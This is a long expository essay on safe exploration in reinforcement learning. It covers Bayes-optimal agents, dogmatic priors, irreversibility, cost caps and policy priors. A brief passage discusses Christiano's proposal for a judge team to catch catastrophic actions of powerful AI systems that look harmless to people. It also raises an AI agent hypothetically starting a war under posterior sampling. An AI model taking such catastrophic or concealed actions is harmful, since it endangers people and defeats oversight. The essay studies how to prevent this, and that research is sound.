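The same calculation applies to failures at steps other than 100. After a failed trial at step k, the probability that the lever will ever work is 1/(k + 3). With γ at 0.9, the calculation rules out further trials after any failure later than step 8. With γ at 0.99, the cutoff is step 98. The less the agent discounts future reward, the longer it keeps trying, but at any fixed γ it eventually stops.

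If the lever starts working at step 200, the agent will probably never find out, and from then on it will earn half of what it could have. It fails by either long-run standard, yet every trial it declined was a bad bet given what it knew. The example also shows that a Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring even when exploration isn't dangerous, since a failed trial here loses only half a reward. Someone who knew that such machines take 500 steps to warm up would have started with a different prior and kept trying.

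### A guarantee where learning is possible

A policy that does well on average over the environments in its prior may still do poorly in the real one. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* partly addresses this. Call a class of environments learnable if we can choose a policy for each γ so that the loss in value from the start goes to zero in every environment in the class as γ approaches 1. The paper states that if a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every environment in it some probability, the Bayes-optimal policy learns it too.

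If some method's loss goes to zero in each environment, its average loss under the prior also goes to zero. The Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest average loss, so its average must go to zero too. Because losses can't be negative, the loss in any environment with positive prior probability is at most the average loss divided by that probability. For example, if the average is 0.001 and an environment has a prior probability of 0.1, the loss in that environment is at most 0.01.

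The Bayes-optimal policy can learn in any class of environments where some method can. In such a class, the exact prior matters less as the agent becomes more patient, though an environment with a tiny prior probability may still require enormous patience. The two worlds behind the one-way door don't form a learnable class, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them, and the choice between a prior probability of 0.4 and 0.6 determines what the agent does.

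### A prior for every policy

The computer scientist Wei Dai asked Cohen why his paper with Catt and Hutter had not recommended Bayes-optimality instead of asymptotic optimality. Cohen answered that we can't say much about how far a Bayesian agent will explore, because almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. He granted that such an agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one. But he saw no assurance that the balance would be right, and he preferred to give a Bayesian agent a mentor where one is available.

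In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which is Bayes-optimal for a prior over all computable environments. The prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and which programs are short depends on the programming language. For an agent that only makes predictions, the choice of language hardly matters, because it changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that there is no comparable guarantee for an agent that acts.

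Their main construction is the dogmatic prior. It starts with any rule that a program can follow, such as that a robot must turn left at every corner. Each environment the robot considers possible gets a twin that is identical as long as the robot turns left, but gives reward 0 forever after the first right turn. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* has a version that can give the twins 99% of the total probability and leave 1% for the original beliefs. A right turn is then worth at most 0.01, because with probability 0.99 it leads to reward 0 forever. As long as the robot expects more than 0.01 from turning left, turning left is the only optimal action.

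Each twin gives the same probabilities as its original for everything the robot sees while it keeps turning left, so the evidence never favours one over the other. The robot may learn a great deal about the streets on its route and predict its own rewards very well, but even after a million left turns it will still believe that a right turn would almost certainly ruin it.

Such a prior can make an agent perform badly even at simple tasks. Leike and Hutter describe a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, for an average reward of 1/3. With a prior that is dogmatic about this policy, AIXI does no better than this, which is worse than guessing by coin toss. In a bandit problem, AIXI can stay forever on any arm with a positive average reward. For any chosen margin, there is a prior under which doing nothing comes within that margin of the highest possible value. If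 the agent has a finite lifetime, then for every deterministic policy there is a prior under which only that policy is optimal.

Leike and Hutter also construct a prior that makes an agent with a finite lifetime indifferent between all its actions. The prior gives equal weight to every possible way of scrambling what the actions do, so no action has better prospects than another, and every policy is Bayes-optimal under this one prior. These results don't depend on the door's symmetry or on missing data, and they show that Bayes-optimality alone rules out no pattern of exploration.

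These priors are hard to rule out, even if nobody would choose them. Leike and Hutter agree that the languages behind them are unnatural, but neither they nor anyone they cite had found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One attempt ranked languages by how easily they simulate one another, but it failed because no stable ranking of that kind exists. Another idea is to require that programs translate easily from an ordinary language into the chosen one, but for a dogmatic prior with the threshold at 0.01, this takes only 7 extra bits. Translation in the other direction is longer for a complicated dogma, but still fairly short for a simple one like "do nothing". Someone would also have to pick the ordinary language.

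Even a simple hypothesis can cause this problem. Kosoy uses the phrase "Bayesian paranoia" for an agent that finds it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell. The agent never lifts its arm, so it never learns that the hypothesis is false. If its current value is 0.50 and lifting its arm would otherwise raise this to 0.51, even a 2% chance of hell makes the movement a bad bet. Too much fear prevents the agent from collecting the evidence that would correct it, whereas an agent with too little fear at least gets evidence, though perhaps only once.

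This is a strong objection to treating Bayes-optimality as a complete standard, but a weaker one to using it at all. Anyone who defends the robot by pointing to its dogmatic prior has to explain why right turns should be deadly, and nothing about streets or robots supports that belief. The argument is then about the robot's assumptions rather than its behaviour, and an outsider can examine those assumptions. The difficulty remains in the door example, where there is no evidence either way.

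### Whose prior should count?

Judging an agent by its own prior tests whether it acted sensibly given what it believed. The dogmatic robot passes this test, and so does the novice pilot who sincerely thought he was talented. Designers can hardly accept it as a safety standard, because they could then make any behaviour count as reasonable by giving the agent a suitable prior.

The designers' prior is a better choice when the question is whether they should have built or released the agent. They know things about the world that the agent may not, and the weighted sum works equally well with their probabilities. Suppose an agent puts the chance of the bad room at 0.4 and goes through the door, while its designers put it at 0.6. By their estimate, it chose an action worth 0.4 when another was worth 0.5, so the shortfall is 0.1. If the designers put the chance at 0.99, the shortfall is 0.49.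 These figures are the same whichever room the agent finds, so the judgement doesn't depend on luck.

An agent that is optimal under one prior can score almost as badly as possible under another. Consider a world where AIXI's first action leads to hell (minimum reward forever) and any other first action leads to heaven (maximum reward forever). Under a prior that gives this world probability 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while policies that start differently score at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is only a relative ideal, because its merit depends on the prior.

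Designers who want a bold agent may also talk themselves into optimistic priors. An outside judge can start from the evidence available before the trial and check which priors it supports. Reasonable judges won't always agree on one number, but they may not need to. If they all put the probability of the bad room between 0.1 and 0.3, they all approve of going through, and if they all put it between 0.7 and 0.9, they all disapprove. If their estimates range from 0.4 to 0.6, they disagree about the decision, but none of them can claim that the agent gave up more than 0.1 in expected value, even though it may actually lose everything.

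### Worlds that the prior leaves out

All these judges assume that the true world is on their list. Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero.

In the two-lever example, the uncertain lever might start giving rewards at step 3, then overheat and wreck the whole machine on its tenth successful pull. The agent's prior excludes this possibility, because in every environment it includes, a lever that has rewarded one pull will reward every later pull. After its first reward of 1, the agent is therefore certain that the lever is safe, and it keeps pulling until the machine breaks. Each pull is optimal under its prior. When the rewards stop, every environment in the prior has probability zero, so the agent can no longer update its beliefs.

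AIXI avoids such gaps among computable environments by including all of them in its prior, but no computer can run AIXI. Kosoy points out that a real agent can only use hypotheses that are computationally simpler than itself, while the world it lives in is more complex than it is. A real agent's prior therefore always leaves out the exact truth. This needn't matter if one of its hypotheses is right about the things that affect its choices. A driver on ice, for example, doesn't need an exact model of the ice, only a rough idea of when the car will slide. The dangerous omissions are those that look harmless until the agent acts on them, like the overheating lever.

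Kosoy has suggested letting the agent use incomplete models, which describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent rates each policy by the worst result that the model allows. If a model of the machine leaves the effect of the tenth pull open, the agent must treat a breakdown as possible. This protects the agent only if the model specifies enough to make some other policy look safe. If the model leaves everything open, every policy has the same terrible worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

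She also suggests giving a small prior probability to a world where all of the agent's assumptions are wrong and shutting down is by far the best action. When the agent sees a pattern that contradicts its other hypotheses, this probability rises and the agent shuts down. This doesn't help with the overheating lever, because everything the agent sees up to the ninth successful pull fits its model perfectly, so the warning comes too late.

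### The difficulty of finding the policy

Even with a good prior, an agent may be unable to work out which action is Bayes-optimal. It has to plan for what it will believe and do after each possible result. With two actions and two possible results for each, a step can go four ways, and ten steps can produce more than a million histories. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) describes exact solutions as intractable and notes that researchers have mostly looked for approximations.

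Where there are no traps, one good approximation to the Bayes-optimal policy is Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws an environment at random and acts as if it were the true one. Kosoy notes that this approaches Bayes-optimality as the agent becomes more patient. The loss from Thompson sampling, relative to the best policy for the true environment, shrinks towards zero. The Bayes-optimal policy can't on average do better than an agent that knows its environment, so the gap between Thompson sampling and the Bayes-optimal policy shrinks too. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem if the designers can list the environments one by one. In practice, the need to list them limits the method to a small number of small environments.

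Posterior sampling no longer approximates Bayes-optimal exploration when the agent faces a one-way door. Suppose the agent believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the room behind the door is good. A Bayes-optimal agent stays at its job. An agent that uses posterior sampling has a 0.1% chance on each draw of picking the world where the room is good and walking through. Staying at the job gives it no evidence about the room, so this chance never changes, and after 1,000 draws there is a 63% chance that it has gone through. Asymptotic optimality requires endless exploration, which almost certainly leads the agent into the trap.

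Kosoy first posed the open question of whether any efficient method could approach Bayes-optimality when the prior contains traps. She later reported that the problem is NP-hard, even when each hypothesis describes a fully predictable world and the problem's size is measured by the number of states, actions and hypotheses. Unless NP-hard problems have efficient solutions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error below some constant divided by the number of hypotheses. That bound weakens as the number of hypotheses grows, so it leaves room for useful approximations.

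A related result concerns an assistant that watches a person act and has to help without knowing their goal. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* proves that choosing the assistant's best action over a finite period is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The assistant knows everything else about the problem, so the difficulty comes from its uncertainty about the goal rather than from a complicated physical world.

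Some priors with traps are easier because the agent can learn about the dangers safely. Kosoy sketches a method for these priors, which she calls an expanding safety envelope. Each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that are safe if it is true, and the agent takes only actions that are safe under every hypothesis it hasn't excluded. As it learns, it excludes more hypotheses, so it can be certain that more actions are safe. For a given prior, a computer can check efficiently beforehand whether the agent will ever run out of safe actions.

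The novice helicopter pilot did much the same by spinning up the blades before lifting off. Kosoy summarizes the principle as optimism where uncertainty can be resolved with little loss and pessimism where resolving it would mean a large loss. The method isn't Bayes-optimal, because it ignores how small a risk is. If the room behind the door had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad, going through would be worth 0.999 in expectation, but an agent that insists on certainty would still stay at its job for 0.5.

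A judge has an easier task than the agent because the judge doesn't have to find the Bayes-optimal policy. Cohen and colleagues only compared pairs of policies for the two levers, and that was enough to show that never exploring was a mistake. With a simulator, a judge can draw many environments from a prior, run two policies in each and compare the averages. This can show that an agent explored badly, but not that it explored as well as possible. It also works poorly for rare disasters. If one environment in a million contains a trap, a judge who draws ten thousand will probably never see one.

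### Taylor and Kosoy on what rationality requires

Kosoy and Jessica Taylor, another AI alignment theorist, disagree about whether Bayes-optimality is the right ideal. Kosoy wanted to define intelligence by diminishing regret. For a given prior, she takes the best possible value in each environment, averages these values, and subtracts the best average that any single policy can achieve. The difference must go to zero as γ approaches 1.

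In the door example, this difference is the value lost by looking through the keyhole. With the handle in place and q at 0.6, it is 0.02 when γ is 0.9 and 0.002 when γ is 0.99, so regret diminishes as γ rises. Without the handle, it is 0.2 at every γ, and no agent can meet Kosoy's condition.

Kosoy and Taylor disagree most clearly about the panel with two buttons. No learnable class can contain both of its worlds, so Kosoy asked what assumption should exclude one or both of them. Taylor would exclude neither. She proposed giving up on regret and instead maximizing expected value under a fixed prior, much as AIXI does.

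Taylor thought that diminishing regret suited limited problems but not decisions about the future of a civilization. In her view, people recognized the dangers of nuclear war and ozone-destroying chemicals by thinking as well as by learning from trials. Nobody could test theories of deterrence by starting wars. She argued that an agent that used posterior sampling and gave a 5% probability to worlds where nuclear war turns out well would start a war with probability 5% in each learning period.

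Kosoy replied that an agent would presumably discard the hypothesis that favours war before acting on it, because that hypothesis predicts that its initial peaceful policy will do badly. More generally, she hoped that our world lets people learn about each danger before they reach it. Taylor found this too optimistic, because most species have died out and people can't safely explore everything that present technology allows.

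Kosoy also thought that a fixed prior didn't explain why an agent succeeds in the actual world. A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over a collection of imagined worlds, but people call an agent intelligent because it succeeds in the actual one, and Kosoy doubted that this success could be a coincidence. Taylor answered that evolution had tried many priors and kept those that suited the world, but she conceded that we still need to explain why any simple prior suits it so well.

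Kosoy also argued that optimism has a good record. The first people to experiment with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions knew too little physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world, and a paranoid Bayesian might never have started. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because if an experiment had destroyed the world, nobody would be left to record it. When Kosoy proposed a prior that favours environments where an agent can learn, Taylor objected that it assumed good luck in general. She wanted the prior to reflect specific reasons why certain actions are safe, just as a theory of gravity explains why things fall.

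Taylor's position is stronger when somebody has to judge a single irreversible trial. Diminishing regret can't be used to judge an agent on a class that contains both buttons, but the agent may still have to press one, and it can choose well or badly given the odds. Kosoy's objections matter more for the choice of prior. They explain why an agent that is optimal under a paranoid prior doesn't seem intelligent, and give designers a reason to prefer priors that allow safe learning where it is possible.

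Kosoy's later notes come closer to Taylor's view. She writes that when a prior contains traps, approximating Bayes-optimality is the only obvious requirement left. She also keeps a limited role for regret by dividing the uncertainty differently. We can treat the two worlds behind the door, like the coin inside the panel, as one world in which chance decides the outcome, so that an agent following the best policy has no regret. Designers can do the same with any uncertainty that the agent can't safely resolve, and require diminishing regret only for what it can learn. The Bayes-optimal policy is the same however they divide the uncertainty.

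For AI systems that act on a user's behalf, Kosoy proposes a subjective regret bound. As γ approaches 1, the system should do as well as the policy that is best for the user according to the user's own beliefs. If the user thinks the room is bad with probability 0.6, the system should stay out, whatever prior its designers gave it. Kosoy would have the system learn the user's beliefs by asking questions, but the user may refuse to answer, change an answer or give two that conflict.

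The bound also guarantees nothing if the user's beliefs are too complex for the system to model. Kosoy worries that such a system could be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe without knowing enough to avoid one, so she adds a measure of dangerousness, which compares the system with a baseline such as doing nothing. Each runs until some later event, such as the arrival of a better system, and then the best policy by the user's beliefs takes over. The dangerousness is the expected value of following the baseline until that event, minus the expected value of running the learning system until then. Both values include what happens after the event, so the measure counts the loss when a system goes through the door, finds the bad room and destroys everything its successor could have achieved.

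Kosoy isn't sure that a useful system can keep its dangerousness low for every such event. The system can learn to predict how a user will answer a question and limit itself to actions those answers support. But a user may change her mind when she hears a good counterargument, and the system can never be certain that no such argument exists.

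## The cost of failures that cannot be undone

To account for irreversible failure, designers can forbid steps that the agent may be unable to reverse, assign the loss a value and compare it with the gain, or cap the probability or amount of loss. These methods can lead to different decisions about the same trial. Suppose a rover at the rim of a crater has a 5% chance of getting stuck if it drives in. The samples inside are worth 80 on average, and the rest of the rover's mission is worth 1,000. If the designers require a 98% chance of getting back out, the rover must stay on the rim. If they compare the expected loss with the gain, the trip is worth making, because 5% of 1,000 is 50, which is less than 80. If they cap the risk for the whole mission at 10% and earlier trips have used up 7%, the rover must stay out today, although it could have made the same trip on its first day.

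### Steps the agent can take back

Moldovan and Abbeel's criterion, a chance of at least δ of getting home when called back, turns the first approach into a number. Formally, an exploration policy π_o meets it if there is a return policy π_r for which

E[ Pr(π_r reaches home from S_T) ] ≥ δ

T is the step at which someone recalls the agent, and S_T is the state it has reached by then. E is an average over the environments the agent considers possible and the paths it might take under π_o. The recall comes with probability 1 − γ on each step, so when γ is 0.99 the agent explores for about 100 steps on average before it has to turn back.

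Averaging possible environments into a single model before calculating the chance of return can make a potentially irreversible action look safe. Suppose a rover can drop down a ledge that is either low enough to climb back up or too high, each with probability 1/2. Its chance of return is 1/2, however many times it tries to climb. But in the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so ten attempts look almost certain to get the rover back up. Moldovan and Abbeel use a similar example to reject definitions of safety based on the average model.

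Moldovan and Abbeel instead give the computer a stricter condition, which uses the average model but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. For a climb that is possible with probability q, the penalty is 2q(1 − q) per attempt, or 0.32 if q is 0.8. Under the average model, the expected number of attempts is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so the total penalty is 0.4 and the estimated chance of return is 0.6 instead of 0.8. This doubles the estimated risk of failure, as they also found in their experiments, but the method can't understate the risk if the rover's beliefs are right.

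Planning then has two stages. The agent first finds, for every state, the return policy with the best penalized chance of getting home. This stage doesn't depend on the exploration goal, so it is an ordinary planning problem. The agent then picks the exploration policy with the highest total of reward and bonuses for reaching unfamiliar places, considering only policies whose average chance of return, after penalties, is at least δ. It takes one action, updates its beliefs and plans again.

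Moldovan and Abbeel first tried the method on simulated grids in which each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares. An explorer that followed the bonuses alone got stuck in places it couldn't climb out of. The safe explorer put off a drop until it had looked at more of the map and found a way back. This works because the agent can see ahead. If it had to go over a ledge to learn the ledge's height, it couldn't find out safely.

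For the second test, Moldovan and Abbeel used height data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. They measured learning by the reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, about the terrain's height.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
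|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The most cautious of these explorers learned more than twice as much as the one with no safety requirement, which soon got stuck in a crater. The requirement also raised the share of squares the agent explored in random grids. Caution helps an agent learn when a mistake would end its learning. But among the three cautious explorers, those that accepted more risk learned far more, and a requirement of 1.0 left the rover unable to explore Mars at all. A rover that required the 0.98 chance but calculated it from the unpenalized average model did as badly as the one with no safety requirement. All the Mars results come from one patch of terrain.

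The 0.98 requirement applies to each plan separately, because the algorithm treats the agent's current position as home each time it plans. Small risks can add up over 15,000 plans, so a rover that meets the requirement every time may still have much less than a 98% chance of returning to its landing site.

### What reversibility leaves out

Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that reversibility is a good rule of thumb for some robots but not a general definition of safety, because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. A surgeon can't undo the removal of a burst appendix, for example, but the operation helps the patient. A rover might do its best work at the bottom of a crater it can never leave, if the interesting rocks are there. The criterion depends only on whether the agent can return, so it doesn't distinguish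 good places the agent can't leave from bad ones.

The criterion can also permit serious harm. If "home" means a delivery robot's starting position, the robot can run over a cat and still get home with probability 1. The designers could include the cat in the state, so that the robot can't return to its starting state once the cat is dead. But if they include everything, the robot can never return, because its battery has drained and its tyres have worn. They have to decide which changes matter, which requires the judgements about good and bad that reversibility seemed to make unnecessary.

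In an earlier version of their paper, Moldovan and Abbeel treated reversibility as one of three meanings of safety, each suited to a different job. A robot crawling through an earthquake site needs a way back because it might get stuck in the rubble. A chemical plant adjusting its process to cut costs has to stay in production, so its operators need expected revenue to cover expenses throughout. For a helicopter, experienced pilots can specify the positions, angles and speeds from which it would land safely if its controls shut down, and the designers can keep it within those ranges. In all three cases, the agent explores as much as it can while meeting a separate safety condition.

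### Putting a price on the loss

If designers know what a failure would cost, they can compare it with what a trial is worth. Let p be the probability that a trial causes an irreversible failure and L the loss if it does. The trial is acceptable when

expected benefit > p × L

The benefit of exploring includes the value of what the agent learns. Both the benefit and the expected loss are measured relative to the best alternative. The expected loss is p × L, where p is the chance of an irreversible failure and L is the loss it would cause. Suppose a helicopter is worth 2,000 and practising a roll would save 50 in later repairs. With a 1% chance of a crash, the expected loss is 20 and the pilot should practise. With a 5% chance, it is 100 and she should look for a gentler exercise. L has to include the work the helicopter would have done later and any harm to other people, which the agent's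 own reward may leave out.

A Bayes-optimal agent makes this comparison automatically, because its expected value already includes every loss in the reward. Writing p and L separately lets an outsider check them. The comparison also permits good irreversible acts, which the reversibility criterion rules out.

A risk that looks negligible in one trial accumulates over many, as does the risk of a trap on every step. If the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 and the trials are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% after 1,000 trials, 63% after 10,000 and 99% after 50,000. To keep the total risk over 10,000 trials to 1%, the risk per trial can be at most about 1 in a million.

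The 63% figure is consistent with the price rule. If 10,000 separate machines each make one trial, the expected number of failures is 1 and the expected total loss is L. If each trial is worth more than L/10,000, the trials together are worth more than L. It is a mistake to round p down to zero because it is small, or to assume that the benefit stays the same. Early trials usually teach more than later ones. Suppose the nth trial is worth 100/n, while p × L is 1 every time. The agent should then stop after about 100 trials, when the chance that it has failed at least once is about 1%. The 10,000th trial would be worth only 0.01 but would still add 1 to the expected loss.

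The rule also requires a good estimate of p, which is hard to get for rare failures. After n independent trials without a failure, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n. A clean record of 10,000 trials is compatible with a risk of 3 in 10,000, and it takes about three million clean trials to support a claim that the risk is below one in a million. If failures are irreversible, each trial also puts the machine being tested at risk of permanent damage.

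Failures may not be independent either. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 10,000 helicopters share a faulty part that will make them crash. The expected number of crashes is still 1, but the chance of any crash is 0.01%, compared with 63% if failures were independent, and if one helicopter crashes, the operator loses the whole fleet. That might ruin an operator who could easily replace one helicopter, so L for the fleet may be much more than 10,000 times L for one helicopter.

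People refuse to put a price on some losses. If L is infinite, p × L is infinite for every action with any risk, so the rule can't be used to tell a reckless act from a careful one. Agents that face unlimited losses may have to abstain or ask for help.

### When waiting has a value of its own

The price rule can approve a trial today that would look like a mistake next year, when more is known. The economists Arrow and Fisher studied this problem for the development of natural areas in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The OECD credits them and Claude Henry, who also published in 1974, with the idea of quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay has this value only when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment cannot be undone and waiting offers a chance to learn more.

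Suppose a dam is worth 10 if a government builds it this year and 9 if it builds next year. The valley it would flood is worth either 0 or 18 in its natural state, with equal probability, so 9 on average. If the government can't learn anything more, it should build now, because 10 is more than 9. But suppose a survey will reveal the valley's value next year. The government can then build if the value is 0 and keep the valley if it is 18, for an average of

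1/2 × 9 + 1/2 × 18 = 13.5

The government should wait. Delay without a survey would be worth only 9, so the chance to learn adds 4.5. This extra value arises because the government can still build next year if it waits, but can't restore the valley once it builds. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the calculation uses only averages.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. An exploring agent often has to act to get information. If the government could learn the valley's value only by flooding it, waiting a year would cost 1 and teach nothing, so the argument for delay would disappear. Likewise, an agent facing the two-button panel learns nothing by waiting.

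This removes one reason for waiting, but the agent should still act only if the expected benefit exceeds p × L. The agent can also look for information elsewhere. A pilot who doesn't know how her helicopter rolls can consult other pilots, use a simulator or practise close to the ground. Each of these makes it worth postponing the dangerous manoeuvre, because she will know more when she attempts it.

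Sometimes one irreversible act can protect others. Imagine ten identical valleys whose common value the government can learn only by flooding one. Flooding all ten at once is worth 100. If the government floods one this year and then decides about the other nine, the plan is worth

10 + 9 × 13.5 = 131.5

The agent should commit to one valley and wait before acting in the others. An operator does the same when testing a new manoeuvre on one helicopter before teaching it to the fleet. This works only if the first case resembles the others and any damage it causes stays local.

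Economists have also questioned how generally learning favours delay. Arrow, Fisher and Henry considered choices that were all-or-nothing or had benefits proportional to the amount of development. Later work found that when a decision-maker can choose any amount, learning does not always favour delay. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognize. But it fails when the decision-maker is strongly reluctant to accept a worse year now for a better one later, which economists call a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution. Somebody who couldn't get through a poor harvest this year may have to clear the forest even though next year's information would be valuable.

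### Capping the risk

In constrained reinforcement learning, designers measure one or more kinds of cost separately from the reward and set a limit on each. The agent's problem is to

maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c1(π) ≤ d₁, …, J_ck(π) ≤ d_k

where J_r(π) is the expected total reward under the policy π, J_c1(π) to J_ck(π) are the expected totals of the k costs, and d₁ to d_k are the limits. A warehouse robot might earn a reward for each parcel it delivers and incur a cost of 1 each time it bumps into a shelf, with a limit of 0.1 on its expected daily cost.

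If a failure can happen only once and is assigned a cost of 1, its expected cost equals its probability, so limiting the expected cost to 0.001 caps the chance of failure at 1 in 1,000. The designers must also choose the period that the limit covers. If it covers one day's work and they run 10,000 robots for one day each, the limit allows an average of up to ten failures.

A limit on average damage can hide the worst failures when failures differ in size. Suppose robot A does 1 unit of damage on one day in ten, while robot B does 1,000 units on one day in 10,000. Both average 0.1 units a day, so both would meet the same limit.

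| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a day's cost reaches 100 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average cost on the worst 1 in 10,000 days | 1 | 1,000 |

Both robots pass a limit of 0.1 on the average. A chance constraint, which limits the probability that the total cost reaches some level C, can tell them apart:

Pr(total cost ≥ C) ≤ d

With C at 100 and d at 1 in 100,000, robot A meets the chance constraint and robot B does not. But the constraint does not depend on how far a cost exceeds C, so losses of 1,000 and 1,000,000 count the same. A limit on conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst cases that make up a chosen fraction of the total, does depend on the size of these losses. The designers must choose a small enough fraction, though. Both robots have an average cost of 1 over the worst tenth of days, so a limit on that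 average would not distinguish them.

Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements should be expressed as constraints like these, separate from the reward for doing the task. If designers instead add safety to the reward as a fixed penalty, they can't calculate beforehand which penalty will produce the safety they want. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Even a penalty that makes the finished policy safe doesn't limit the harm the agent does while learning. With a constraint, designers can state the limit directly, in units such as collisions per day.

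A common way to solve the constrained problem is to turn the cap back into a price. The algorithm maximizes

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

and adjusts λ during training, raising it when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. This spares the designers from guessing the penalty. But λ rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, which is too late if the first violation destroys the machine. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the constrained formulation doesn't by itself explain how to keep within the limits during exploration.

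Another argument for caps is that most safety requirements have a point beyond which reducing risk further makes no useful difference. That is plausible for bumps against a shelf, but less so for irreversible disasters. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 100 with a 0.9% chance of disaster and another earns 99.9 with a 0.01% chance. Under a cap of 1%, the agent must choose the first, even though giving up a thousandth of the reward would remove almost all the danger. Designers can avoid this by combining a cap with a penalty for the remaining risk.

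Critics object that constraints only move the alignment problem, which is how to make an agent behave as its users intend. Designers can write a faulty cost function as easily as a faulty reward function, for example by leaving out a danger. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs. They conjecture that a list of prohibitions would be easier to learn and reuse than a reward function that mixes everything together. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whichever product an agent is assembling, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another.

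The reply gives a good reason for separating the two, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. A robot that has learned never to hit people may still lock them in a storeroom if nobody has made a rule against it. When the missing rule concerns a failure that can't be undone, the designers may not discover the gap until the failure has happened.

### Catastrophes and foresight

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. In his model, an agent works in episodes, and a transcript is the complete record of an episode's observations and actions. If a real episode produces a catastrophic transcript, the agent fails immediately. Christiano judges a learning method by how likely it is to fail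 this way and how much reward it earns if it doesn't.

The agent has a judge who can decide whether any transcript, including an invented one, is catastrophic. The judge can work before the agent first acts in the real world but can't approve actions during an episode. For a weak system, the judge may be a person. A powerful system might do catastrophic things that look harmless to people, so Christiano thinks its judge should be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent.

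With unlimited access to the judge, the agent can make its mistakes in hypothetical episodes instead of real ones. Before each real episode, the designers search all possible environments for one in which the agent would produce a catastrophic transcript. If they find one, they train the agent on it with a reward of −1 and search again. A competent agent eventually learns a policy that avoids catastrophe in every environment. The search takes far too long in practice, so Christiano suggests training a second system to invent situations in which the agent fails. He doesn't expect this to be enough by itself, because the second system may miss a situation that later occurs in reality.

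The procedure can succeed only if some policy avoids catastrophe whatever happens. A critic pointed out that this is a strong assumption if the judge looks only at outcomes, because any catastrophic outcome could occur in some environment regardless of what the agent does. For example, a meteorite could strike the street while the car is parked. So either the designers must limit what the environment can do, or the judge must consider the agent's decisions as well as their results.

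In Christiano's model, a transcript should count as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that we can fairly expect it to handle them. One critic replied that this aims to prevent only the catastrophes the agent could have foreseen. Another participant defended some leniency, because an agent ordered to prevent every catastrophe might spend most of its effort predicting disasters and building defences against them instead of doing its job.

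It is hard to decide how much foresight to demand. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 miles per hour past a row of parked vans when a child runs out between two of them. The car had no sign of this child, but anyone who knows that children live on the street could have foreseen that one might appear. Parfit's evidence-relative standard would require the car to slow down if the available evidence about such streets shows that 20 is too fast, even if the car's own model of children is poor.

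A learning agent starts exploring before it knows which actions are dangerous. It can avoid a foreseeable catastrophe if somebody gives it the relevant knowledge before the first trial. To avoid catastrophes that nobody can foresee, it can only stay close to situations that people already understand.

### Starting from a policy that is already safe

Designers can supply that knowledge as a careful policy. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, describe an algorithm called SOOPER that is given such a policy, perhaps trained in a simulator or on old records, and falls back on it when exploration becomes too risky. This "policy prior" is a complete rule for choosing actions, unlike a Bayesian agent's prior, which is a set of probabilities.

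The designers first set a budget d for the expected total cost of an episode. At step t, the agent considers an action and estimates the cost of taking it and then following the careful policy for the rest of the episode. It may take the action only if

cost so far + γᵗ × pessimistic estimate of later cost < d

The agent may try an action only if what it has already used, plus the estimate for the action and careful driving afterwards, stays within its budget. Otherwise the careful policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. A tight turn followed by careful driving would use at most 5 more, after discounting, so the agent may try the turn. If the estimate were 7, the total would be 11 and the careful policy would take over. Because each check includes the careful driving that would follow, an action that passes leaves enough of the budget to finish the episode safely.

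The estimate is pessimistic because it includes a penalty wherever the agent's model of the environment is uncertain. As the agent collects data, the penalty shrinks and more actions pass the test. The agent tries bold actions inside the learned model, where a simulated episode ends whenever the careful policy would have taken over. When that happens, the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have obtained, so it has an incentive to find better routes that stay within the budget. A bonus for uncertainty encourages it to collect data that will enlarge the set of safe policies.

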